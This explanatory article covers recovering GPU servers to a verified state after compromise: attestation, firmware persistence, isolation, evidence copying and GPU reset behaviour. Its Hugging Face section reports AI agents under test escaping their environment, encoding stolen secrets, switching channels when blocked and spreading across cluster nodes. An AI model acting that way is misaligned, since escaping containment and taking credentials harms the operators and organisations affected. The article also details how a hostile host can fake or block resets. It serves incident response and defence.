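# Re-establishing a trusted state on AI accelerators after suspected compromise

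## What a trusted state is, and where an attacker's code can remain in an AI server

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best documented are NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). Accelerators sit in servers that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. When an intruder may have controlled such a server, or an AI agent has acted on it outside its authority, the operator must return it to a state that others can verify, without relying on any software the intruder could have changed.

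Suppose a server with eight GPUs answers requests to a language model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) studied NVIDIA's security hardware on a similar machine, which had two AMD processors and eight 80 GB H100 GPUs. For a week, an intruder had administrator rights on the server's host, meaning the main CPUs and their operating system, which load the GPU driver and give the GPUs their work. The operator has since closed the account and patched the flaw. What must be true of this machine before it may hold model weights again?

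A machine is in a trusted state when its operator knows and has approved all the code and settings that can affect its behaviour, and has checked them using a component the attacker could not change. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Reading the firmware version from the host's command line is not enough, because an intruder who replaced the driver could make the command print any version number.

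Checking therefore has to begin below the host. A root of trust is a component, usually a small chip or an on-die processor with code in read-only memory (ROM), that everyone assumes behaves correctly and that all other checks depend on. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues' *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force that defines much of the vocabulary, says that manufacturers have to vouch for roots of trust because these components generate no evidence about themselves. The H100's root of trust is the Foundation Security Processor. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it boots from unchangeable ROM inside the GPU and starts at power-on, independently of the host.

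The remaining terms describe how a result from that component reaches someone who can act on it. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of code or configuration, recorded by the device. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the input changes. Attestation is a signed report of a device's measurements, sent to another party for checking. The verifier is the party or service that checks the report and decides whether to trust the device. A reference value is the measurement the verifier expects for an approved version of a component. Gu and colleagues found that an H100's report holds 64 measurement records. NVIDIA runs both a remote verifier and a service that supplies the reference values.

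Birkholz and colleagues describe a use of attestation that is close to the case of the eight-GPU server. A service holding a machine-learning model releases the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the receiving device has passed attestation. The operator can return the weights to the server in the same way, by having another machine release them only after checking evidence the intruder could not forge.

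### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages, each loading the next. Under secure boot, each stage runs the next only if its signature is valid, which shows that the holder of an accepted key approved the code. Under measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next, so that someone can check later which code ran and with which settings. Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, by an engineer at the flash-memory vendor Infineon, calls secure boot proactive and measured boot reactive, which correctly describes their timing but not the difference in what they establish.

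An intruder can leave the server's signed Linux kernel unchanged but edit its command line, the text that the bootloader passes to it, to turn off the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. Secure boot still lets the kernel run because the signature covers the kernel file, which has not changed. Measured boot can detect the edit if the bootloader records the command line. According to GNU documentation, GRUB, a common Linux bootloader, records every command it executes and the kernel's command line if its module for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a small security chip that keeps measurements) is loaded. Measured boot can also detect a rollback, in which the intruder installs an older, validly signed version with known flaws, because the older version's hash differs from the current one's even though its signature may still pass.

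Secure boot stops an unsigned kernel from running, whereas measured boot alone lets it run and records it, so the intruder controls the machine until somebody reads that record. Neither mechanism helps much against an attack that changes a running kernel in memory after the last measurement.

A vendor's assurance that firmware is authenticated does not establish that it is up to date or correctly configured. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the root of trust and secure boot together ensure the GPU runs only "authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". They add attestation as a further step to establish that the device runs the correct firmware version with the correct configuration.

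### Why a later stage cannot erase an earlier record

A record of start-up would be worth little if malicious code could tidy it afterwards. A TPM prevents this by keeping measurements in registers that software cannot write directly. Software can only extend them:

new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, which for simplicity is 0.

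Let code in ROM load a bootloader B, which loads a kernel K. Before B runs, the ROM code hashes it and extends the register:

r₁ = H(0 ‖ H(B))

B then hashes the kernel and extends the register again before starting it:

r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(K))

A verifier that knows the approved B and K can compute r₂ for itself and compare.

Now the intruder replaces B with an altered bootloader B*. The ROM code hashes B* before B* runs, so the register already holds r₁* = H(0 ‖ H(B*)). To hide the change, B* would have to bring the register to r₂. It can extend the register with any value, any number of times, but unless it finds a second input with the same hash, the register reaches r₂ only from r₁, and r₁ only from 0. Getting back to 0 would take an input whose hash is zero. For SHA-256, brute force on either problem needs on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the machine resets the register, but the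 ROM code then runs first and measures B* again. Arthur and Challener make this point in *Platform Configuration Registers*, where they write that extending is a one-way hash, so nobody can remove a measurement.

The rule protects existing entries but does not ensure that they were accurate when recorded. B* can start an altered kernel while extending the register with the hash of the approved one. The entry for B* still makes the final register value wrong, but the verifier has to disregard every later entry. If the intruder controls the code that takes the first measurement, that code can record H(B), run B*, and leave a register value that matches the expected one. A TPM cannot detect this because, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, it collects no measurements itself and depends on another component to supply them. The first measurement therefore has to come from code the intruder could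 not change, which in practice means code in ROM or a separate chip that checks the firmware before it runs.

### Where code and settings remain

Reinstalling the operating system after an intrusion would leave most of the programmable parts in NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX H100/H200 server untouched. These parts hold firmware, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as software in non-volatile memory, meaning memory that keeps its contents without power. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, has 26 firmware entries for the server, some of them for alternative makes of the same part. The entries cover the power supplies, the drives and the small programmable logic chips (CPLDs) on the boards. They also cover the TPM and the external roots of trust, which are separate chips that check other components' firmware but have replaceable firmware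 themselves. An earlier edition, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 24.08.1*, also has entries for the network cards, including the BlueField-3, a data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own general-purpose processor cores.

The GPU's own code comes from two places. Some of it, including the start-up firmware (VBIOS), is stored in flash memory on the GPU board. The firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU while it runs, comes with the driver and is stored in an ordinary directory on the host's disk, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. A disk reinstall replaces the GPU System Processor's firmware but not the code in flash memory. Settings can persist separately from code. For example, confidential computing mode is a hardware mode that shields a workload's memory from the host and can attest to what was loaded. The switch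 for this mode can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, according to Gu and colleagues.

Whether that mode was on during the intrusion affects what the intruder could reach. With it off, a host administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. When Gu and colleagues scanned the whole 16 MB register window of an H100 from the host, 7.94% of the fields returned non-zero values with the mode off and 0.02% with it on. That 0.02% was 1,042 fields, and no public documentation explains what they all do.

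The table covers a machine of this class. "Yes" means that a change would survive if the attacker managed to make it. Signature checks prevent many changes to code, but fewer changes to settings. A disk reinstall here means installing a new operating system from a clean source, and a power cycle means cutting mains power to the whole machine.

| Place | Where the code or settings sit | Survives host reboot | Survives disk reinstall | Survives power cycle | What checks it at start-up |
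|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Memory chips in the GPU package | Possibly, if nothing resets or wipes the GPU | Possibly, for the same reason | No | Nothing; it needs wiping |
| Driver-loaded GPU firmware | Host disk, with a running copy on the GPU | Yes, on disk | No | Yes, on disk | The GPU's security processor checks the signature |
| GPU firmware and mode settings | Flash and EEPROM on the GPU board | Yes | Yes | Yes | The GPU's boot ROM and, if present, an external root of trust check signed code |
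| GPU fuses, including the device key | The GPU die | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing below them; a verifier checks the key's certificate |
| Host UEFI (start-up firmware) and its settings | Flash on the motherboard | Yes | Yes | Yes | An external root of trust, if present, checks the code; the TPM keeps measurements |
| Baseboard and GPU-board management controllers | Their own flash and working memory | Yes | Yes | Flash yes, working memory no | An external root of trust, if present |
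| Network cards and DPUs | Flash on the card; a DPU may also hold an operating system | Yes | Yes | Yes | The card's own boot code, depending on the model |
| NVLink switches (links between GPUs) | Flash on the GPU board, or a separate switch tray | Yes | Yes | Yes | The switch's own boot checks, depending on the model |
| Disk contents | Host drives | Yes | No, if the reinstall covers every drive | Yes | UEFI secure boot, if on, checks the bootloader and kernel; most files go unchecked |
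| Disk controller firmware | Non-volatile memory in the drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | The drive's controller, depending on the model |
| Cluster control plane | Other machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing on this server |

An attacker's code can keep running on the baseboard management controller (BMC) when a power command restarts only the host. The BMC is a separate small computer on the server board that controls power, sensors and firmware updates, and it runs even when the host is off. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* lists different resets for different components: new BMC firmware takes effect after a BMC reset, new host and GPU-board firmware after a chassis power cycle, and new firmware in the external roots of trust and CPLDs only after someone cuts power to all the power supplies.

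NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in a widely deployed BMC firmware package and nine working exploits. An attacker who controls the BMC can write to the flash that holds the host's start-up settings and switch off secure boot, which NVIDIA's researchers tested on a real system. If an operator cleans the host but not the BMC, the attacker may therefore be able to switch the host's protections off again.

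An attacker could also reach the GPU board through the BMC. On Hopper-generation boards with eight GPUs, the flaw described in NVD's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* could let an administrator on the BMC gain administrator access to the board's own management controller. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw on the newer GB200, GB300 and B300 systems. Vendors patch such flaws, but whether an intruder could have used one depends on the version that was running while they had access.

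Larger systems have more places where an attacker's code can remain. An NVLink switch tray for the GB200 has its own BMC, start-up firmware, logic chips, external root of trust and operating system, according to NVIDIA. Wiping a drive may not be enough, because the disk controller may have a separate microcontroller and firmware, according to TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks*. Lenovo's update procedure for one server loads new drive firmware from the host with a standard utility and administrator rights. An attacker's changes can also remain outside the server, in the cluster control plane, which is the software on other machines that assigns jobs, hands out credentials and supplies system images. If the attacker altered an image there, reinstalling the server from that image puts the alteration back.

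### What the attacker is assumed to have had

The number of rows in that table that the operator must treat as suspect depends on an assumption about the intruder. Most later decisions depend on the same assumption.

The mildest assumption is that the attacker had only a workload, meaning a job, a container or a rented virtual machine with access to a GPU. GPU memory, any files the job could write and any credentials it could read are then suspect. Firmware can be ruled out only if the barrier between it and the job held. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes a flaw in the VBIOS of eight-GPU Hopper boards, CVE-2024-0141, that let someone with a tenant's access to a GPU write to a register that should have been out of reach. The stated consequence was denial of service, so the flaw is not evidence that a tenant could plant code. But it does mean that whether an attacker was confined to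 the workload depends on the firmware version as well as on the attacker's account.

In the eight-GPU server, the attacker controlled the host, so every row is in question, including the control plane if the host held credentials for it. In their threat model, Gu and colleagues assume that such an attacker can flash the GPU's VBIOS, use the BMC, and detach and reattach GPUs. The attacker still lacks the vendor's signing keys and cannot alter ROM or fused keys. Recovery can therefore start from the ROM and fused keys, provided that they have no exploitable flaw.

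Physical access or stolen signing keys remove part of that starting point. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential computing mode addresses basic physical attacks, such as placing a device on a bus to read its traffic, but that sophisticated ones are outside its scope. An attacker with a stolen firmware-signing key can defeat secure boot, but the altered firmware will have a new hash, which a verifier with sound reference values will reject. An attacker who can also sign reference values can make that hash look approved. An attacker with a device's private attestation key can deceive the verifier without altering firmware, by signing a report full of correct measurements for a machine that never produced them.

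## Containing the incident and choosing how deep the rebuild must go

The operator of the eight-GPU server usually has to act before knowing which of these assumptions holds, so the first steps should limit the harm without destroying the evidence that would settle the question. The operator isolates the machine, copies its contents, finds a way to manage it that the intruder did not control, and works out which other machines the intruder may have reached. How much to rebuild depends on what these steps reveal.

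### Isolating the server

*Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues in Google's guidance on secure and reliable systems, says an operator can quarantine a machine by disabling its port on the network switch or by turning off networking on the machine itself. An intruder with administrator rights can turn the machine's networking back on, so the eight-GPU server needs its switch port disabled.

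To isolate a GPU server, the operator has to disconnect all of its network links. Besides ordinary Ethernet, these usually include fast links that carry GPU traffic to other servers, a management port for the BMC, and perhaps a separate storage network. On some servers the BMC can also share a port with the host. Rack-scale systems such as the GB200 also connect GPUs in different servers through NVLink switch trays. Closing the Ethernet ports leaves that connection open, so the operator may not be able to isolate a single server on its own.

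The operator should leave the power on at first. Cutting it would stop the intruder's code but also erase the working memory of the host, GPUs and BMC, which may hold the only trace of code that was never written to disk. If the operator cannot close every connection quickly, cutting the power is safer.

Isolating the affected machines does not stop the intruder from using credentials they have already copied, since those work from anywhere. The operator has to revoke those credentials at once and issue new ones only when the machines that will hold them are clean.

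People also forget about quarantined machines, and Perry and colleagues warn that a newcomer may reconnect one. They suggest putting conspicuous stickers on the machines and keeping a list of their network hardware addresses, with an alert if one of those addresses reappears. For GPU servers, the list should include the parts' serial numbers, because a technician who takes a network card from a quarantined server as a spare also takes whatever is in its flash memory.

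### When to act

It is hard to decide how long to watch an intruder before doing anything visible. According to Perry and colleagues, responders generally agree that the operator should fully understand the attack first. In one of their examples, a team rebuilds six compromised systems without knowing how the attack began. The attacker, still active on another system, sees the six go offline and may destroy whatever else is within reach. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* (2025), a countermeasure from the US cybersecurity agency, also puts scoping first, because an operator who misses a machine may have to remove the same intruder repeatedly.

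Perry and colleagues make an exception for an attacker who is already taking sensitive data or destroying systems. This exception will often apply to a server that holds model weights, since nobody can recall copied weights.

Their general advice also rests on the premise that "there's a human on the other side of the attack". That premise failed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 7,677 recorded actions for the busiest day, which is more than five a minute around the clock. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a passage from the company's timeline, which says that the agent switched channels when one was blocked and kept returning to earlier leads. Such an intruder can do more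 than a person could during a day spent watching it. Removing it from one machine at a time is also less likely to work, because it will try the alternatives almost immediately. Both points favour cutting off every suspect machine at the same time, even if some turn out to be clean.

For a single server, much of the conflict goes away because isolating it and rebuilding it are separate steps. The operator can isolate it within minutes and wipe it a week later, and the only drawback of the delay is idle hardware. The conflict remains when the intruder may control other machines and would notice this one disappear. The operator then does better to prepare to isolate all the suspect machines and revoke their credentials, and to do both at once.

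Investigation and recovery can run in parallel. Perry and colleagues recommend assigning them to separate people who stay in close contact, so that the recovery team learns of new findings before it rebuilds the wrong thing.

### Copying evidence before wiping it

Each repair destroys the evidence about the layer it repairs. Reinstalling the operating system overwrites the disk, and reflashing (writing a fresh copy of the firmware into flash memory) overwrites the only copy that could show whether the intruder changed the firmware. If that copy was altered, the operator has to suspect the same component in every machine the intruder reached.

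Investigators copy memory first because it is the easiest evidence to lose. A copy made through the host passes through software the intruder may have changed, so it can reveal a compromise but can't rule one out. Confidential computing mode, if it was on, hides GPU memory from investigators too, so they may be unable to copy it at all.

A technician can read flash memory without relying on any software on the server by attaching an external reader to the chip. This takes time and physical access, so an operator with hundreds of suspect machines would probably do it on only a sample of them. A GPU's attestation report is easier to collect, and the intruder could not forge one without the device's private key. The operator should request the report before any reset, because a restart produces new measurements.

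Logs held outside the server are often more useful than anything on it. At Hugging Face, according to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in the agent's traffic. Investigators could read the rest once they had reproduced the key the agent had used to encode it. A company that rotated only the credentials from the first scan and then deleted its logs would have left most of the exposed secrets in use.

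The operator may also want to save data from the server. CISA advises extreme caution, since a backup of an infected system can carry the infection into the rebuilt one. On an AI server, this data is often a training checkpoint, a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training. Files in some common checkpoint formats can run code when loaded. It may therefore be better to use an older checkpoint from storage the intruder could not write to, even if that means losing days of training.

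### Finding a clean way to manage the machine

An operator normally repairs a remote server through its BMC, using an image from a provisioning server and a password from a shared store. The intruder may have compromised any of these. Perry and colleagues tell recovery teams to ask early whether their own tools are compromised. In their example, the attacker controls several laptops and the server that configures them, so rebuilding the laptops first would achieve nothing. Perry and colleagues suggest building a new configuration server on a quarantined network, with a fresh operating system and settings entered by hand, then using it to set up other machines.

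For the eight-GPU server, this means a new computer for the administrator, a management network that the old machines cannot reach, and images whose hashes the operator has checked against the supplier's. If the BMC is suspect, sending it a command proves little, and someone has to take a console to the machine and disconnect the mains by hand. Perry and colleagues include such out-of-band management systems among the devices whose credentials may need changing.

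The responders' own messages also need protection. An attacker logged in to a team member's account could follow the whole recovery in the chat, so Perry and colleagues suggest setting up a new messaging system on newly bought, inexpensive laptops.

Hugging Face wanted to use language models to analyse the attack logs, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. An operator who plans to do the same needs some GPUs that are not suspected of compromise.

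### Setting the scope

A machine becomes suspect if the intruder's access may have extended to it or if it has the same flaw the intruder exploited. If the intruder reached a system that distributes configurations, Perry and colleagues count that system as in scope, and possibly every machine that received a configuration from it. In their example of a shared flaw, an attacker enters one web server, and 20 others run the same vulnerable software. The team has to check whether the attacker entered those too, and has to fix them either way.

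In a GPU cluster, containment should also cover machines that share an administrator password, a BMC password, a system image or a vulnerable driver version with the first suspect machine. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agent administrator access to several clusters at Hugging Face because someone had set up the account incorrectly.

The operator also needs to date the first intrusion, since that date determines which backups and images are old enough to use. Perry and colleagues suggest looking for a point where the monitoring data changes. If the data shows such a change, the operator has to go back at least that far. If nobody can establish when the attacker began making changes, large parts of the infrastructure may need to be rebuilt from scratch.

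### A ladder of responses

The table lists four responses from shallowest to deepest, each including the ones above it. The downtimes are order-of-magnitude estimates for one server, since they depend heavily on the operator's tools and spare stock.

| Response | What the attacker is assumed to have had | Evidence that calls for it | Downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the workload from a clean image | A job or container only | Misuse within the job's own account and files, and no known way out of it on the installed versions | Minutes |
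| Reinstall the host | Possibly administrator rights on the operating system, but no route to the firmware | New accounts, altered system files, gaps in the logs, or a known escape route that was still open | Hours |
| Reflash the firmware | Administrator rights on the physical host or the BMC | The access itself is enough; unexpected measurements or changed settings strengthen the case | Several hours to a day, with a mains power cut |
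| Replace parts | Physical access, a stolen signing key, or a working exploit against a root of trust | A part fails its checks after reflashing, or nobody can check it | Days to weeks |

When a deeper response is necessary, the operator should work from the bottom up. Altered start-up firmware could tamper with a newly installed operating system, so the firmware has to be clean before the reinstall.

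A restart is enough only if the barrier between the job and the host held. In 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a hostile GPU program can get past that barrier, using an attack they call GPUBreach. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, an unprivileged program gained administrator rights on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The attack depends on the physical behaviour of the card's memory chips, and the H100 uses a different type of memory, so the result does not establish that an H100 would fail in the same way. Still, it weakens the case for only restarting after someone has run deliberately hostile code on a GPU. If the machine holds model weights, reinstalling the host is worth the few hours it takes, because it removes the doubt about the operating system.

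The general guidance from CISA and from Perry and colleagues mostly stops at reinstalling software. CISA's steps are to verify the clean images, wipe the affected systems, reinstall the software and apply patches, with no step for firmware. Perry and colleagues prefer reinstalling to deleting the malware, because a team may not have found all of it. They add in a footnote that a team facing a sophisticated attacker may need to reinstall the BIOS or even replace the hardware.

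In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed why a reinstall may not be enough, in a finding it named Cloudborne. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server (a whole physical machine) from IBM's cloud, added a user account to the BMC, made a harmless one-bit change to the BMC's firmware, and gave the server back. When they rented the same machine again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the account but not the altered firmware. IBM responded by reflashing every BMC between customers, including those that reported up-to-date firmware. Reflashing those matters because altered firmware, like an altered driver, can report any version number.

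Reflashing hundreds of servers takes a cluster out of service, and failed updates can ruin some boards. It adds little for parts whose firmware the operator can check by other means, such as a GPU whose signed measurements match the reference values. But many parts in an AI server produce no such measurements, and a host that an intruder has controlled cannot be trusted to check them. For those parts, reflashing is the more practical way to be sure of the firmware, even if implants are rare and signature checks now block many of them. This holds only if the update process does not run through code the intruder could have altered.

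Perry and colleagues note that on a Chromebook, which checks its software at every start, recovery can be as simple as turning the machine off and on. Recovery is far less simple on a GPU server, because some parts have strong start-up checks and others have none that the operator can see.

Replacing hardware, rather than reflashing its firmware, makes sense when the part that should do the checking is itself in doubt, or when a component keeps failing after a clean reflash. The new part arrives with its own firmware and needs the same checks as the old one before the operator can trust it.

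A rebuild at any depth can bring back the flaw that let the intruder in. Perry and colleagues call this a common pitfall with "golden images", the standard system snapshots from which operators install machines. If the snapshot contains the vulnerable software, so does every server restored from it. Removing one flaw may not be enough. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents compromised an internal package service in early July, and agents then left their test environment through a separate, previously unknown flaw in the same service. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* adds that the first compromise caused an outage, which led OpenAI to investigate and lock down the service before it understood the full scale of the problem.

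### The Hugging Face recovery

Hugging Face is one of the few operators to have published how it recovered from an attack by AI agents. Its technical timeline is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026). The agent began the campaign on other companies' systems and spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own.

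There it gained what Hugging Face calls node-level access, meaning control of a machine in the cluster rather than just one job on it. noze dates this to 11 July and reports that the agent spread to eleven nodes. The last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

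In its disclosure of 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had closed the flaws the agent used to get in, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It checked its container images and published packages and found them clean, which an operator needs to know before rebuilding anything from them. When OpenAI asked on 20 July for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found, the company had already revoked them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

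Press reports say Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* traces the figure to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an industry group's report that Hugging Face contributed to. Hugging Face's own disclosure gives neither a fraction nor a node count, so the figure depends on the post-mortem.

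The rebuild was reportedly this large because the agents had scattered code from their security tests across the systems, and the team struggled to tell it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. When in doubt, the team rebuilt a system from a clean image, so the recovery was much larger than the eleven nodes in noze's account would suggest. Unless an operator has enough automation to rebuild on suspicion, it has to work out what each leftover file was for.

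The disclosure lists no measures for firmware or GPUs. It does not mention reflashing, attestation, or whether any of the affected nodes had accelerators. The omission may have been reasonable, because according to noze's account the agent took credentials from Amazon's EC2 cloud service, so at least some of the nodes were probably rented virtual machines. A customer's administrator rights on such a machine do not normally reach the physical server's firmware, which is the cloud provider's responsibility. On the eight-GPU server, the intruder controlled the physical host, so the same kind of rebuild would leave the firmware in doubt.

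## Clearing running state: GPU resets, memory wipes and power cycles

After isolating the eight-GPU server and copying the evidence, the operator can stop whatever the intruder left running. Code that exists only in working memory disappears when the component holding it restarts. But each reset restarts only some components, and most resets rely on software that the intruder may have changed.

| Reset | Who issues it | What it clears | What it leaves | Could a compromised host or BMC fake or block it? |
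|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the process | Host operating system | The job and its hold on GPU memory | Possibly the memory's contents; the driver and GPU firmware | The host could do both |
| Reload the driver | Host operating system | The driver's state and the running copy of the firmware it loads | The host kernel, switch settings and flash | The host could do both |
| Function-level reset | Host kernel or hypervisor | The running state of one GPU | Other GPUs, the host and flash | The host could do both |
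| Bus reset | Host kernel, through the bridge above the GPU | The running state of every device below the bridge | The host, the BMC and flash | The host could do both |
| Host reboot | Host operating system or BMC | The running kernel and, usually, GPU state | The BMC, possibly a DPU's operating system, and flash | Whichever of the two issues it could do both |
| Removal of all power | A technician, or a remotely switched power strip | All working memory, including the BMC's | Flash, fuses, disks and stored settings | Neither, if a person unplugs the cables |

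### Resets that start on the host

When a process ends, the driver controls what happens to the memory the process used. Gu and colleagues report that, with confidential computing mode off, the driver normally sends wipe commands to the GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory. An altered driver can omit those commands.

Reloading the driver starts a new copy of the GPU System Processor's firmware. On Linux, the driver unloads once no program is using the GPU, unless an administrator has turned on persistence mode to keep it loaded. The manual for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing GPUs, also describes a memory scrub that runs when the driver starts with error-correcting code (ECC) turned on. The scrub prepares the memory for error checking and erases old data as a side effect. An administrator can turn ECC off, and the setting survives reboots, so an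 intruder may have disabled the scrub in advance.

A function-level reset returns one device function to its initial state over PCIe, the bus that connects GPUs to the host. The PCIe specification requires that no secrets from the device's previous use remain readable after this reset, but the operator has no simple way to check that a given GPU complies. The nvidia-smi tool issues a function-level reset by default and a bus reset on request. Both need administrator rights and idle GPUs. NVIDIA's manual warns that some parts of the board may not return to their initial state, and recommends a power cycle if a GPU is unhealthy afterwards. The warning names GPU generations from the early 2010s, but the current manual still includes it.

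In a bus reset, the bridge above the GPU sends the reset signal, so the reset depends less on the GPU's own logic. According to the Linux kernel patch note *PCI* (2024), this method works only when the GPU is the sole device below its bridge. The patch added a command that resets every device below a bridge at once.

An intruder with administrator rights can block either reset without altering the kernel. The Linux kernel's *sysfs-bus-pci* documents a file, reset_method, that sets which resets a device may use and in what order. Writing an empty string to that file disables resets, as Narkhede and Donthineni note in the patches that introduced it. The intruder can also make nvidia-smi report a reset that never happened, so the operator should reset the GPUs from a freshly booted clean system.

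A reset can also put an intruder's change into effect. Gu and colleagues report that a change to confidential computing mode takes effect only at the next GPU reset, and a change to the ECC setting only after a reboot. An intruder who turned either off may have left the change pending, so the operator should check both settings after the reset as well as before it.

### Reboots and removal of power

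An intruder can fake a host reboot with kexec, a Linux feature that starts a new kernel without running the start-up firmware again. The screen can show the usual messages while the intruder's code stays in memory. Ordering the reboot through the BMC avoids this if the BMC is not compromised. On many servers, though, anyone with administrator access to the host can send commands to the BMC over a local connection without a password, so an operator who distrusts the host has reason to distrust the BMC too.

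This dependence is hard to avoid in rack-scale systems. In NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence*, the operator powers on the compute trays by sending a network command to each tray's BMC. The checks that follow test whether the right services are running and the NVLink connections are active, but a rack could pass all of them with an intruder's code present.

A power cycle ordered in software leaves the BMC's standby power on. To clear the BMC's working memory, a technician has to disconnect every power supply, and a DGX H100 has six. In 2008, Halderman and colleagues showed that memory chips can keep their contents for seconds after losing power at normal temperatures, and much longer if the chips are cold. Leaving the server unplugged for a few minutes is a simple precaution.

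In a large data centre, the operator may prefer to switch off the outlets remotely. This is nearly as good as unplugging the servers by hand if the intruder could not reach the power strip's controls. A strip that measures current also gives evidence, independent of the server, that the power went off.

### Resetting GPUs that share NVLink

On NVIDIA systems older than the Ampere generation (2020), the operator cannot reset a single GPU if NVLink connects it to others, and must reset all the connected GPUs in one command. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* gives the rules for later systems. On Ampere systems with NVLink switches, an individual reset works only while Fabric Manager, the service that configures the switches, is running. Otherwise, the operator must reset all the connected GPUs and switches together. On Hopper and later systems, including the eight-GPU server, individual resets work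 whether or not Fabric Manager is running.

After a compromise, the operator should reset all eight GPUs and their switches together. NVLink can let one GPU read and write another's memory, so a GPU still running the intruder's code might interfere with one that has just restarted. On Hopper systems, nvidia-smi resets all the GPUs and switches if the operator doesn't specify a GPU.

Some operators divide a server among several virtual machines and use a separate service virtual machine to manage the switches that connect its GPUs. When the service machine shuts down, the switches keep their configuration unless they receive a bus reset, according to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide. The guide also describes nvswitch-audit, a tool that reads the switches' routing tables and shows which GPUs can reach each other. The tool does not work on the newer B200 systems.

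On shared Ampere servers, the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) resets the GPUs and temporarily assigns them to the service machine, which sets up their links. The hypervisor then assigns the GPUs to the customer without another reset, because a reset would leave the links inactive. The customer therefore has to trust the service machine, which controlled the GPUs after their last reset. On H100 and later systems, the service machine no longer receives the GPUs during link setup.

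AMD GPUs connected by the company's XGMI link form a group called a hive. AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems* warns operators not to assume that resetting one GPU leaves the rest of its hive undisturbed. The effect depends on the GPU generation, the firmware, the PCIe layout and the traffic between the GPUs. Clearing the whole hive at once is safer on AMD systems too.

### Memory wiping in confidential computing mode

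When confidential computing mode is on, the GPU's Secure Processor, SEC2, controls the wipe instead of the host. SEC2 can trigger a soft reset of the GPU, which wipes the GPU's memory and deletes all the session keys that protect traffic between the GPU and the virtual machine using it. The reset does both before the memory becomes visible on the system bus. Otherwise, a hostile host could read the model weights before they were wiped. Gu and colleagues drew this account partly from NVIDIA's patents because the GPU's firmware is closed, so it is stronger evidence of the intended design than of how a particular H100 behaves.

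SEC2 also wipes memory while the GPU is in use. In this setup, the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts to protect it from the host. When the driver frees a large block of GPU memory, it divides the block into chunks and writes a command to zero each one. It signs the commands with a key that it shares with SEC2 and puts them in a buffer that the host can also read and write. SEC2 checks each signature, zeroes the chunk, and then updates a semaphore, a value in memory that signals completion. After the last chunk, the GPU flushes its caches and sets a final semaphore for the whole block.

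The host cannot alter the commands without breaking their signatures, but Gu and colleagues found that the semaphores that signal completion have no such protection. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, and the system has no keys for messages from SEC2 back to the driver. An attacker on the host can therefore tamper with the semaphores. If the attacker could also stop a command from reaching SEC2, the driver might allocate memory that still held old data as if it had been wiped. The study did not demonstrate stealing data this way. The attacker would also need a way to read the memory afterwards, because the GPU's firewall still blocks the host from accessing it.

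The commands are unencrypted, so the host can also see when wiping happens. NVIDIA later gave the scrubbing channel its own signing and encryption keys, but the driver did not yet use the encryption key. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Because of these weaknesses, a full reset is better for recovery than a wipe that the driver reports as complete. A reset does not depend on the scrubbing channel, although the operator still has to know that the reset happened. Proving to an outside party that memory was erased is harder, and this proof matters most when the security processor may be compromised.

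### What earlier GPUs left behind

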